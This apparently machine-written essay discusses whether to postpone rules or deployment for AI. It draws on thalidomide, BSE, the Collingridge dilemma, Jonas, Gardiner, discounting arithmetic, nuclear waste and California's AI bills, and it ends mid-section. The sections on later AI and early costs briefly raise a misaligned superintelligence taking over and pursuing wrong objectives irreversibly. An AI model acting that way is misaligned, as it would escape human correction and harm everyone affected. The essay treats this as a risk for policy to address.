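# Deferring Decisions about AI, and the Cost of Ignoring Early Warnings about Technology

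## What it means to defer a decision about a technology

Deferring a decision about a technology means leaving open, for now, whether people may develop or use it and on what terms. Governments, regulators and companies do this routinely, usually because nobody yet knows enough about the technology's effects. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the practice controversial. Its effects on work, politics and security are hard to foresee, and people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy often advise waiting until more is known.

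Deferring a decision about a technology can mean different things. *Deferral of rules* means postponing laws or other limits while the technology continues to spread. *Deferral of deployment* means postponing the technology's use or further development while researchers study its effects. A legislator who shelves an AI bill for another session and a laboratory that holds back a new model for another six months of testing may both cite a lack of evidence. But the legislator's delay leaves the public exposed to the technology, while the laboratory's delay keeps the public from using it and from any good it might do.

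Whether a delay holds a technology back depends on what happens when nobody decides. If a product needs permission before sale, it stays off the market until the regulator decides. Otherwise, companies can keep selling it while legislators are undecided. Companies have mostly developed AI without having to ask permission. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, described most states as in "wait-and-see mode" while companies released more powerful applications ever more quickly. In those conditions, deferring rules is the easiest way to wait because nobody has to do anything.

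### Thalidomide in the United States

Deferring deployment takes more effort, as the American history of thalidomide shows. By 1957 Germans could buy this sedative over the counter, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency the month before.

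Federal law had required evidence of a drug's safety before sale since 1938, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object. If the FDA didn't object in that time, the drug went to market automatically, and Kelsey recalled that this happened at least once, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But if a reviewer declared an application incomplete, it counted as withdrawn, and the company had to resubmit it, which started a new 60-day period.

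Kelsey used this rule repeatedly, as Bren (2001) recounts in the FDA's magazine. Richardson-Merrell's toxicity studies were too short, its data on how the body absorbed the drug were inadequate, and its clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to well-designed studies. The company's representative telephoned, visited, and complained to Kelsey's superiors that she was nit-picking. In December 1960 a doctor, Leslie Florence, reported in the *British Medical Journal* that patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the limbs. Kelsey asked the company about it at once. She also began to wonder about the drug's effects in pregnancy, because she had learned in wartime research on the malaria drug quinine that embryonic rabbits could not break quinine down at all. On 25 May 1961 she wrote to the company that it appeared to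 have known of the nerve damage without disclosing it frankly. In reflections quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), she recalled that the representative thought the letter slightly libellous.

In November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects. Half the mothers of deformed children whom he questioned had taken the drug in the first three months of pregnancy. German authorities took it off the market ten days after he warned the manufacturer, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. Bren gives the toll as more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, against 17 in the United States. The worldwide figure is an estimate, and *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* points out that nobody knows the true number.

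The American deferral still let thalidomide reach patients. While its application was pending, Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors "for investigational use only". Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* put the number of doctors at 1,231, compared with earlier estimates of about 100. The doctors gave the drug to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant.

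According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, Kelsey refused thalidomide because the evidence for its safety was inadequate. She suspected that the drug might harm a fetus, but researchers traced the birth defects to it only about a year later. Routine tests on rodents had found thalidomide non-toxic, so more of the same tests might not have revealed the danger. The decisive evidence came from women who took the drug in countries that had not waited. A country that defers deployment can learn from others in this way only if some of them go ahead, and if all countries go ahead, none avoids the harm.

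### Putting off the decision and putting off the thinking

Kelsey asked questions while she postponed a binding answer, but other officials have postponed the questions too. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* illustrates this with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which veterinarians identified as a new disease of British cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass BSE to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Many suspected that BSE had come from scrapie, a disease of sheep, but experiments on whether scrapie could infect cattle did not begin until 1996. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected animals without symptoms were entering the food chain.

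Throughout this period the British government reassured the public by citing the absence of evidence of harm, when no one was looking for any. The editors say this confuses "no evidence of harm" with "evidence of no harm". This matters for the argument about waiting because a delay like Kelsey's gives the next decision-maker more evidence, while a delay like the British government's let people go on eating the beef and left the evidence much as it was.

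### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The phrase "until we know more" also groups together several gaps in knowledge, and a delay affects each one differently. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* separates them as follows.

- *Risk* is a state in which people know both the possible outcomes and their odds. Asbestos has been a risk in this sense since 1965, because doctors knew which lung diseases and cancers it caused and how often.
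- *Uncertainty* is a state in which they know the outcomes but not the odds. From 1969 scientists could name the danger in feeding antibiotics to farm animals, which was that resistant infections might spread to humans, without being able to say how likely it was.
- *Ignorance* is a state in which even the outcomes are not all known. Before 1974 nobody had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, so no assessment of the gases included the possibility.

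Under risk, a delay can at most refine a calculation. Under uncertainty, study may supply the missing odds, so waiting is most promising there. Ignorance is harder to deal with because nobody knows which study to commission, but something can still be done. When manufacturers introduced CFCs, chemists already knew that the gases were artificial, persisted in the environment, and would disperse everywhere. Anyone could have inferred that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. The European Environment Agency suggests treating such properties as warning signs in their own right.

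The agency's editors also distinguish *societal ignorance*, where nobody has the knowledge, from *institutional ignorance*, where somebody has it but the people deciding do not. Kelsey's letter of May 1961 concerned institutional ignorance, since the company seemed to know about the nerve damage and the regulator had to learn of it from a medical journal. Waiting alone does little to reduce institutional ignorance, but a duty to disclose may end it quickly. Governments are likely to have this problem with AI, because companies now do most of the leading research. Just Security reported that all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models released in 2022 came from industry.

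There is no record of comparable technologies from which to calculate the odds for AI's future as a whole, so that future is not a matter of risk. People disagree about what kind of outcome to expect as well as how likely it is. Just Security reported that a significant portion of AI developers apparently saw a real danger that their work threatened human existence, but acknowledged in the same article that such concerns might be overblown, or that AI might itself help to solve the problems of governing it. Such wide disagreement about outcomes people can already name is a sign of uncertainty.

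Ignorance about AI, unlike uncertainty, concerns outcomes that nobody has named, so no spread of forecasts can measure them. The reasons to expect such outcomes are indirect. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, an abstract of 2026, calls the social effects of AI in its early stages "notoriously unforeseeable" and points to its quick succession of versions, its opaque workings, its use across many sectors at once, and the chance that one failure will set off others. People can also predict correctly what a machine will do and still have little idea of its effects. In 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted that by 2020, or shortly afterwards, students would hold Socratic dialogues with a computer tutor, and systems capable of such a conversation did appear close to that date. Yet Croy (1996), who quotes the prediction in *Collingridge and the Control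 of Educational Computer Technology*, observed that the developers of computer tutors had not made the effects on students and teachers a primary concern.

### Warnings, entrenchment and the Collingridge dilemma

An *early warning* is a reasoned, public claim that a technology may do serious harm, made before anyone has established the harm. Florence's letter about nerve damage was an early warning, but Kelsey's suspicion about pregnancy was not while she kept it within the FDA's correspondence, because it was not public. An early warning can be wrong, and one whose predicted harm proves absent or negligible is a *false alarm*.

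Someone who hears an early warning and waits for confirmation is betting that the technology will still be easy to change when confirmation comes. By then, the technology may have undergone *entrenchment*, the growth of investment, habits and interests around it that makes it hard to change. This happens partly because other technologies adapt to a successful one, so changing it means changing them as well. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that early choices can also harden into norms, market positions and even regulation.

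*Reversibility* is the ease with which people can undo a step. It includes both stopping a technology and repairing its effects, and one may be possible without the other. The German authorities took only ten days to stop thalidomide, but the injuries were permanent. Refusals can also be reversed. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with a patient registry and at least monthly pregnancy tests for women who might conceive. The FDA had remained free to change its decision, but patients who could have used the drug in the meantime had gone without it.

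In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know the effects are coming and can still change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. In the early stages, people can control a technology but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This problem is called the *Collingridge dilemma*. His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or the drain on non-renewable resources. Decades later, when everyone could see these effects, the car's design and use had become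 very difficult to alter.

Collingridge never set out his argument formally, but Croy does. In his version, a technology is at either an early stage or a late one. If it is early, nobody knows what to change, so control is not possible. If it is late, change is expensive and slow, so control is not feasible. Croy then disputes the first premise, arguing that most technologies are somewhere in between, where people can predict consequences to some degree. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car of 1908 because people had eighty years of experience with cars. Genus and Stirling find a related idea in Collingridge's own work, that experience with similar decisions may be enough to avoid a big mistake even when nobody yet has working knowledge of the particular technology.

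The objection is a good one, and it weakens the dilemma without removing it. Collingridge claimed only that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which describes a tendency. If there is a middle period in which people know something and can still act, its value depends on how long it lasts and whether they have the means to use it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support among those means. A government may lack any of these even when it has the knowledge.

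### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is a rule for acting against possible harm before the science is certain. Governments gave it an influential wording in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992): "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..." In wider use, the principle applies to serious harm of any kind.

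The Rio wording is milder than many people on either side of the debate suppose. It rules out one excuse for deferring rules. It does not require states to defer deployment, although a ban could be among the cost-effective measures, and it lets them postpone action for other reasons. It also doesn't set the level of evidence at which a threat begins to count. The European Environment Agency lists several possible levels, ranging from "scientifically based suspicion" and "reasonable grounds for concern" to "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of criminal law. Two people can accept Principle 15 and still disagree about whether to act, because one requires only suspicion and the other requires something near proof. The agency regards the choice of level as a political decision, since it determines who bears the consequences if the decision is wrong. It accepts that excessive precaution also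 has harms, including lost innovation and abandoned research.

### Three positions on waiting

Most positions on AI and other new technologies fall into three groups. Some people say *do not wait*. They would adopt limits in response to early warnings, and defer deployment where the danger is grave enough, because limits will be harder to impose once the technology is entrenched. Others say *wait for evidence*. They would leave the technology alone until somebody has shown a harm, because rules written in ignorance will probably address the wrong problem and will prevent useful inventions. A third group says *decide provisionally*. They would act now, but in a form that people can easily correct later, which was Collingridge's remedy.

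Part of the disagreement is about values, especially how much present benefit to give up for the sake of people who come later. Much of the rest is about facts, such as whether people learn about a technology's effects during a delay, and whether they learn about them before the technology becomes entrenched. Other factual questions are how much harm societies have suffered by ignoring early warnings that proved right, how often early warnings have been false alarms, and how much harm needless caution has done. For AI, another question is what governments and companies have done with the warnings they already have.

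## The case against waiting: the problem passes to later people

Opponents of waiting argue that someone eventually has to make a postponed decision, that this is usually not the person who postponed it, and that the decision is harder to carry out by then. Their argument has four premises.

1. While the people responsible postpone a decision, the technology spreads, and its makers and users settle the matter in practice.
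2. The further the technology has spread, the more it costs to correct.
3. The people who pay for the correction are not the people who postponed it.
4. What anyone learns in the meantime does not make up for the extra cost.

People who postpone a decision make a bad choice only for themselves if they are also the ones who bear the consequences. Delay may even be a good choice if the problem gets no harder to correct, or if people learn enough while they wait.

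The first premise applies when people defer rules, but not when they defer deployment, as Kelsey did. With AI, the delay has mostly been in the rules. European lawmakers took more than three years to pass the AI Act. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compares this with estimates that developers were using four to five times more computing power each year to train their models, while their algorithms became about three times as efficient. A law drafted at the start of such a period describes older systems than people are using by the end.

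But the Centre for Future Generations also thinks that the AI Act may have come too early. The Act could commit institutions to a course that does not fit how AI develops, and the centre expects it to be hard to amend. Entrenchment is therefore a reason to fear bad early rules as well as delay.

### Jonas on people who do not yet exist

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) explained why it matters morally who bears the consequences of an act. He argued that earlier ethics, in maxims such as "love thy neighbor as thyself", assumed that the person who acts and the person affected are alive at the same time. Nobody blamed a person for the distant, unintended effects of a well-meant and well-considered act, because people had too little power for such effects to matter much.

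Jonas thought modern technology changed this because its effects are often irreversible and add up over time. Each generation therefore acts in a situation that its predecessors never faced and that their experience does little to explain. For these conditions, he proposed a new imperative to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", and he addressed it to governments more than to individuals. He thought it had to be a separate duty because Immanuel Kant's test, the best known in modern ethics, could not supply it. Kant had asked whether a person could, without contradiction, will that everyone act on the same principle. Jonas pointed out that a person can want to sacrifice the future for a present good without contradiction.

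Jonas also saw ignorance as a reason to defer deployment. He held that people now have more power to act than to foresee, so that "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint". People who advise waiting for evidence usually draw the opposite conclusion, that too little is known to justify limits, and would defer rules instead.

He doubted that elected governments would do this. They answer to groups that can put pressure on them, and "the non-existent has no lobby". Those responsible will be dead by the time the people they harmed can complain.

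Jonas's imperative concerns only threats to the continuation of human life, so it offers little guidance about a drug that injures thousands of people or a technology that puts many out of work. His appeal to ignorance also applies to withholding a technology, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of that either. And he conceded in the same address that he didn't know how to justify the imperative, because he believed that modern science had destroyed the basis for justifying such a norm. His political point doesn't depend on any of this. A legislature can accept a duty to later people and still neglect it, because those people have no votes.

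### Gardiner on why each generation passes the problem on

Jonas described a gap in representation. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) used the case of climate change to try to show that this gap produces the same behaviour in every generation. Burning fossil fuel gives people cheap energy at once, while much of the harm arrives long afterwards. Gardiner cited an estimate that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air a thousand years from now.

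To isolate the difficulty, Gardiner imagined generations that never overlap. He called the result the Pure Intergenerational Problem and defined it by two claims:

- Almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all generations restrict their pollution to the outcome in which none does.
- Each generation, when its turn comes to decide, prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

A hypothetical example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose that restraint lowers a generation's well-being by 2 units and spares the next generation a loss of 5. If every generation restrains itself, each one after the first is better off by 3 than if none had done so. But whatever its predecessor did, each generation is better off by 2 if it does not restrain itself. The first generation has the least reason to cooperate, because it would lose 2 without having benefited from any earlier restraint.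 Once it declines, the second has received nothing and faces the same choice, and so does the third.

The structure resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Countries or companies can sometimes escape it by agreeing on penalties or refusing to deal with anyone who cheats, but generations that never meet can do neither. Gardiner later called the resulting behaviour "intergenerational buck-passing". Ordinary self-interest and a harm that arrives late are enough to produce it.

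Passing the problem on also makes it worse. Gardiner argued that inaction makes the eventual change in climate larger, and so more expensive to live with, and that it allows more investment in fossil-fuel equipment, which makes it harder to switch to other energy sources. Delay can also harm people whom the problem would otherwise have missed. If a problem would have harmed generations A, B and C, and A does nothing, the harm may last long enough to reach D and E. Conditions may even become so bad that a later generation has to harm its own successors in self-defence.

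Real generations overlap, and parents commonly make sacrifices for their children. Gardiner accepted that this overlap complicates his model but did not think it removed the basic problem. His model assumes that benefits come early, harms come late, and institutions favour the people now living, so it fits some technologies far better than others. It fits thalidomide poorly, because the drug injured children within months, when the people who had sold it were still there to answer for it.

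### How the cost of delay adds up

A simple calculation shows when it pays to correct a technology early. Suppose that a correction costs 1 billion now and that the price doubles every ten years as the technology becomes entrenched. In thirty years it will cost 8 billion. To compare this with a payment today, economists discount it, which means asking how much money one would have to invest now to have 8 billion by then. At 3 per cent a year the answer is about 3.3 billion:

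8 billion ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ 3.3 billion

On these figures, waiting costs more than three times as much as acting now, but this result depends heavily on the assumed discount rate and the assumed growth in the cost. The table gives the cost of making the same correction after thirty years, in billions in today's money. Waiting is cheaper wherever the figure is below 1.

| Cost doubles every | 1% discount rate | 3% | 5% | 8% |
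|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 15 years | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 30 years | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Waiting generally costs more when the price of correcting a problem grows faster than the discount rate. A price that doubles every ten years grows by about 7.2 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, waiting breaks even if the price doubles about every 23 years.

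Waiting can also be cheaper because the correction may turn out to be unnecessary. Somebody who acts now pays 1 billion in any case, while somebody who waits pays the later price only if the technology proves harmful. With the price doubling every ten years and a 3 per cent rate, waiting has the lower expected cost if the chance of harm is below about 30 per cent. This assumes that people learn in time whether the technology is harmful, which they may not, and that it does no damage in the meantime. If a harmful technology also did 50 million in damage each year, the threshold would drop to about 23 per cent.

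None of these growth rates is a measurement, and measured ones are hard to find. Gardiner reported that carbon dioxide emissions were growing at about 2 per cent a year, which would raise them by 22 per cent in ten years and 35 per cent in fifteen, and double them in about 35. If the cost of correction grew only as fast as emissions, a discount rate of 3 per cent would favour waiting. Gardiner would reply that the cost grows faster, because carbon dioxide accumulates and each new power station adds to what must be replaced. He also warned that politicians like to stress uncertainty and calculations with high discount rates, because both make inaction look excusable. *A Perfect Moral Storm*, a Times Higher Education review of his later book, points out that cost-benefit results on such long-term problems depend greatly on how one values future costs today.

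The cost of correction can also fall. The price of solar panels fell by roughly nine-tenths during the 2010s, so a country that replaced its coal plants with solar at the end of the decade paid much less than one that did so at the start. But panels became cheap largely because governments had subsidised them and manufacturers had learned from making so many. The countries that waited benefited from those that acted early, as American patients had benefited from the German experience with thalidomide.

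Discounting also treats the people who save 1 billion today and the people who owe 8 billion later as if they shared the same money. If the first group invested its billion at 3 per cent, the second would inherit about 2.4 billion and still be 5.6 billion short. If the first group spent the money, the second would owe all 8 billion. Even where waiting comes out ahead in the table, later people benefit only if somebody sets the savings aside for them.

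### When to start preparing

Critics of waiting also point to lead time, because people often have to invent a correction before they can make it. The calculation so far assumes that they can make it on the day they pay for it.

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell took Ng's point to be that such AI is too far off to worry about. He replied that the right time to start depends on how long it takes to prepare a solution as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work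 would take.

The latest safe starting date is the date of the harm minus the time needed to prepare. If preparing for the asteroid due in 2069 took twenty years, work could wait until 2049, but if it took forty-five, work should have begun in 2024. Someone who doesn't know which figure is right, and who would lose everything by starting too late, has to plan for the longer one.

Russell also rejected the comparison with Mars. Nobody is moving billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat when they got there.

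Three years earlier, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had replied similarly to Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent said it would take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell answered that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. They also questioned how far ahead experts can see. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

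Russell is right about the timing, but the asteroid comparison makes his case look easier than it is. Astronomers would know the date of the collision, the asteroid's path and the physics of deflecting it. In 2019 nobody knew when superintelligent AI would arrive, what form it would take, or whether work on existing systems would apply to it. Someone who likes Ng's comparison could fairly object that early preparation is wasted if it prepares for the wrong thing. Russell had an answer to part of this objection, because he believed the fault lay in the existing practice of giving machines a fixed objective, which gave researchers something definite to work on.

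The lead-time argument also supports less than some people who use it want. It justifies beginning research, training officials and drafting plans, all of which people can do while postponing binding limits. According to *Book Review*, a 2020 Slate Star Codex post about Russell's book, Russell ended his chapter on the debate with a remark to the effect that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to begin preliminary work, without panic or a ban on research. If the question was only whether to begin thinking, Russell and Ng disagreed less than their analogies suggest.

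### Whether later people will be better placed

The most serious objection to the argument is that later people may find the problem easier, even if it has grown. They will know more, will probably be richer, and may have AI systems that can do much of the work. In that case it would be odd, and perhaps unfair, to ask people who are poorer and know less to deal with the problem today.

Greater wealth only partly offsets the higher cost. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people will be about 1.8 times as rich in thirty years. A bill of 8 billion will then be as hard for them to pay as 4.4 billion would be today, which is still far more than the 1 billion that correction would cost now. To keep the burden level, incomes would have to grow as fast as the cost of correction, by about 7 per cent a year.

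Economists have usually counted this advantage already when they choose a discount rate. In a standard formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, the rate is

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

where *δ* is the extra weight given to the present simply because it is the present, *g* is the growth of income, and *η* measures how much less an extra unit of money matters to a richer person. With *δ* at 1 per cent, *η* at 1 and *g* at 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. Two-thirds of the discount in the earlier example therefore comes from the assumption that later people will be richer, and nobody may use that assumption a second time as a separate reason for delay. It can also fail. If the neglected technology did so much damage that incomes fell by 1 per cent a year, the same formula would give a rate of zero, and the 8 billion would count in full.

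### Nuclear waste

Governments have faced this choice for decades with nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so the people who used the electricity have to decide how much of the work of disposing of it to finish themselves.

One option is to bury spent nuclear fuel deep in rock and seal the tunnels, as Finland plans to do more than 400 metres down. The generation that used the electricity then pays for the disposal, and later generations do not have to do anything. But if the containers fail, or if somebody finds a good use for the fuel, later generations will have great trouble getting it back. The other option is to keep the waste retrievable. Later generations can then apply better methods, but they also have to guard the waste and remain competent and solvent enough to do so.

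Between 1967 and 1978, workers placed about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste in Asse, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony, Germany, with no plan to take them out again. Groundwater has been seeping in since 1988. In 2013 the German parliament passed a law requiring the drums to be removed, and the operator's plans have put the start of that work in 2033 at the earliest. The people who will pay to correct this mistake had little or no part in the original decision.

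The United States shows what can go wrong when a country leaves the decision open. Under a 1982 law, customers of nuclear power companies paid a fee into a disposal fund, and the federal government promised to begin collecting the waste by 1998. It never opened a repository for spent fuel, mainly because of political opposition to its chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The fuel is still at the power stations, and taxpayers have paid the companies more than 10 billion dollars in damages. An earlier generation set money aside, as the discounting argument requires, but its successors inherited the money without a place to put the waste and passed the problem on again.

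Some delay is sensible on technical grounds. Forty years after leaving the reactor, spent fuel gives off only about a thousandth of its initial heat and radiation, which makes it much easier to handle and bury. Waiting a few decades therefore lowers the cost of this particular correction, contrary to the premise that delay raises it. Waiting longer helps much less. As a compromise, a 2006 French law requires the country's deep repository to stay reversible for at least a hundred years. This gives later people a real choice as long as the present generation also builds the repository and pays for it. If the present generation leaves the decision open without doing so, later people will inherit the waste with neither a repository nor the money for one.

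### Leaving problems to later AI

In discussions of AI, the hope that later people will be better informed becomes the bolder hope that machines will solve whatever problems humans leave. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse examine this hope in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most research and speeds up progress enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can substitute for human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade.

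They describe the sceptic's case as a dilemma. If superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other problem will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems. Either way, the only thing to work on now is alignment.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the case for waiting. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, spending more today on searching for drugs by hand has limited value. They also think that nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences will probably come late enough for most of the preparation to wait. But they identify several kinds of problems that people cannot safely leave to later AI systems.

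Some problems arise before there is a superintelligence to help solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, nobody could ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control the superintelligence.

The chance to deal with other problems comes before the problems themselves. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may influence how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years.

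Institutions can also be too slow. A treaty may take years to negotiate, even with clever advisers. Terms of office also last for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen by voters and company boards long before.

Finally, some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Both would then have a reason to sign an agreement to share before the outcome is known, but the winner would have no reason to sign one afterwards. So it is not always easier to decide once more is known.

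MacAskill and Moorhouse favour delay in some cases. They suggest that states might agree, for a time, not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, so that people could use superintelligent advice before settlement begins. Deferring deployment in this way gives the help time to arrive before the problem does. Leaving a problem to later AI is likewise reasonable only if somebody makes sure that the problem does not progress before the AI is ready.

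The sceptic's case for postponement depends on the forecast of an intelligence explosion. If none comes, the case fails, because there will be no superintelligent adviser to leave the problems to. If one does come, wealth may grow quickly enough to change the earlier arithmetic. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century's worth of progress might more than double average incomes. If that happened within a decade, income would keep pace with a correction whose cost doubled every ten years. They add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety. But AI that accelerated research would probably also accelerate the spread of new technologies, so there is no good reason to assume that the cost of correcting them would still take ten years to double.

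### When the bill arrives early

All of these forecasts put the effects of AI much sooner than those Jonas and Gardiner had in mind. If a century of change could fit into a decade, many of the legislators and executives who postpone decisions about AI will live to see the results, and some will still be in office. The claim that delay burdens other people then needs restating, because the burden may fall within the same generation, on a later government, on workers who had no say, or on countries that do not build the technology.

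This makes the problem easier in one respect. Jonas thought that fear could take the place of virtue when the consequences were near enough to affect the people deciding. People who are alive at the same time can also bargain, sue, vote each other out of office and agree on penalties, none of which is possible between Gardiner's separate generations. The remaining problem is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between rival companies and states. Gardiner thought this was more tractable than the problem between generations, although he doubted that the world had institutions strong enough to enforce an agreement. The Centre for Future Generations suspects that governments may cooperate seriously on AI only after grave incidents force them to.

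However, a short timescale does not always protect later generations. An official who expects to leave office in two years can pass a problem on as easily as one who expects to die before it matters. Some of the possible harms would also last. Dafoe and Russell argued that part of the danger is that putting a system more intelligent than its makers to work on the wrong objective might be irreversible. If that happened, both the people who had postponed precautions and everyone born after them would suffer the consequences.

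## The case for waiting until there is evidence

Calculations of the cost of delay assume that somebody knows which correction to make and only has to choose when. People who want to wait for evidence doubt this. They think a legislature that acts in ignorance will often make the wrong correction and then find the mistake hard to undo.

### What can go wrong with an early rule

Supporters of waiting can cite the AI Act as an example. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it classed AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. A chatbot that can write a contract or a computer program on request has no single intended use, so legislators had to draft separate rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

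The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect that the idea of a "high-risk" domain may be a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they point out that one program in an insurance office may decide claims while another only turns scanned forms into text. Risk may vary far more between tasks within a domain than between domains.

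An early rule can also become entrenched. The Centre for Future Generations worries that this could happen with the AI Act. Once a rule is in force, officials hold posts that depend on it, and companies that have paid to comply gain if new competitors have to pay too.

Those companies are usually the established ones, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If tests and paperwork cost 2 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 1 billion spends 0.2 per cent of it on them, and a company with revenue of 5 million spends 40 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a safety concern. If licensing leaves only a few firms with powerful models, many applications will depend on the same model, and one flaw will expose them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows.

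How serious these dangers are depends on the rule. A law with an expiry date does not need repealing, and legislators can exempt small firms. A 2026 Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for developers that earned at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Careful drafting is less able to keep a law from targeting the wrong harm.

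### Who wants to wait, and for what

People who call for evidence-based AI policy disagree about how much evidence they need and what should happen until they have it. Seventeen researchers gave the position its best-known statement in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, September 2024). They held that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risk should meet a high standard. They did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be, but they plainly did not apply it to every rule. They wanted more disclosure by developers, thought a registry of capable models might help, and asked for a system to detect early signs of danger "as soon as possible".

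They also wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 attempts at some crime succeed with a search engine and 12 succeed with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is then 2 in 1,000, and policymakers who attributed all 12 successes to the chatbot would overestimate the benefit of restricting it.

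Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, turned this research method into a condition for acting. In December 2024 he argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" (quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the main reply to this school, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). In the passage, he sets no date and gives nobody the job of measuring the risks, so the condition could remain unmet indefinitely. If people compare each new model with the one before it, a series of small increases in risk may also never seem worth regulating, even though together they amount to a large one.

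Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, appealed to evidence when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to audits. Several members of Congress from California had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Newsom agreed that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

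Newsom asked three experts, one of them among the seventeen researchers, to help design a better rule, and they reported in June 2025. His deferral ended that September, when he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. In the meantime, the rule had become milder and the evidence had grown a little, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised their own assessments of the biological risk from their models.

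### Narayanan and Kapoor on estimates of catastrophe

Anyone who says that the evidence is missing has to explain why expert estimates of the danger do not count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor do so at length in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which concerns the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that none of the three ways they know of to justify a probability to a sceptic works in this case.

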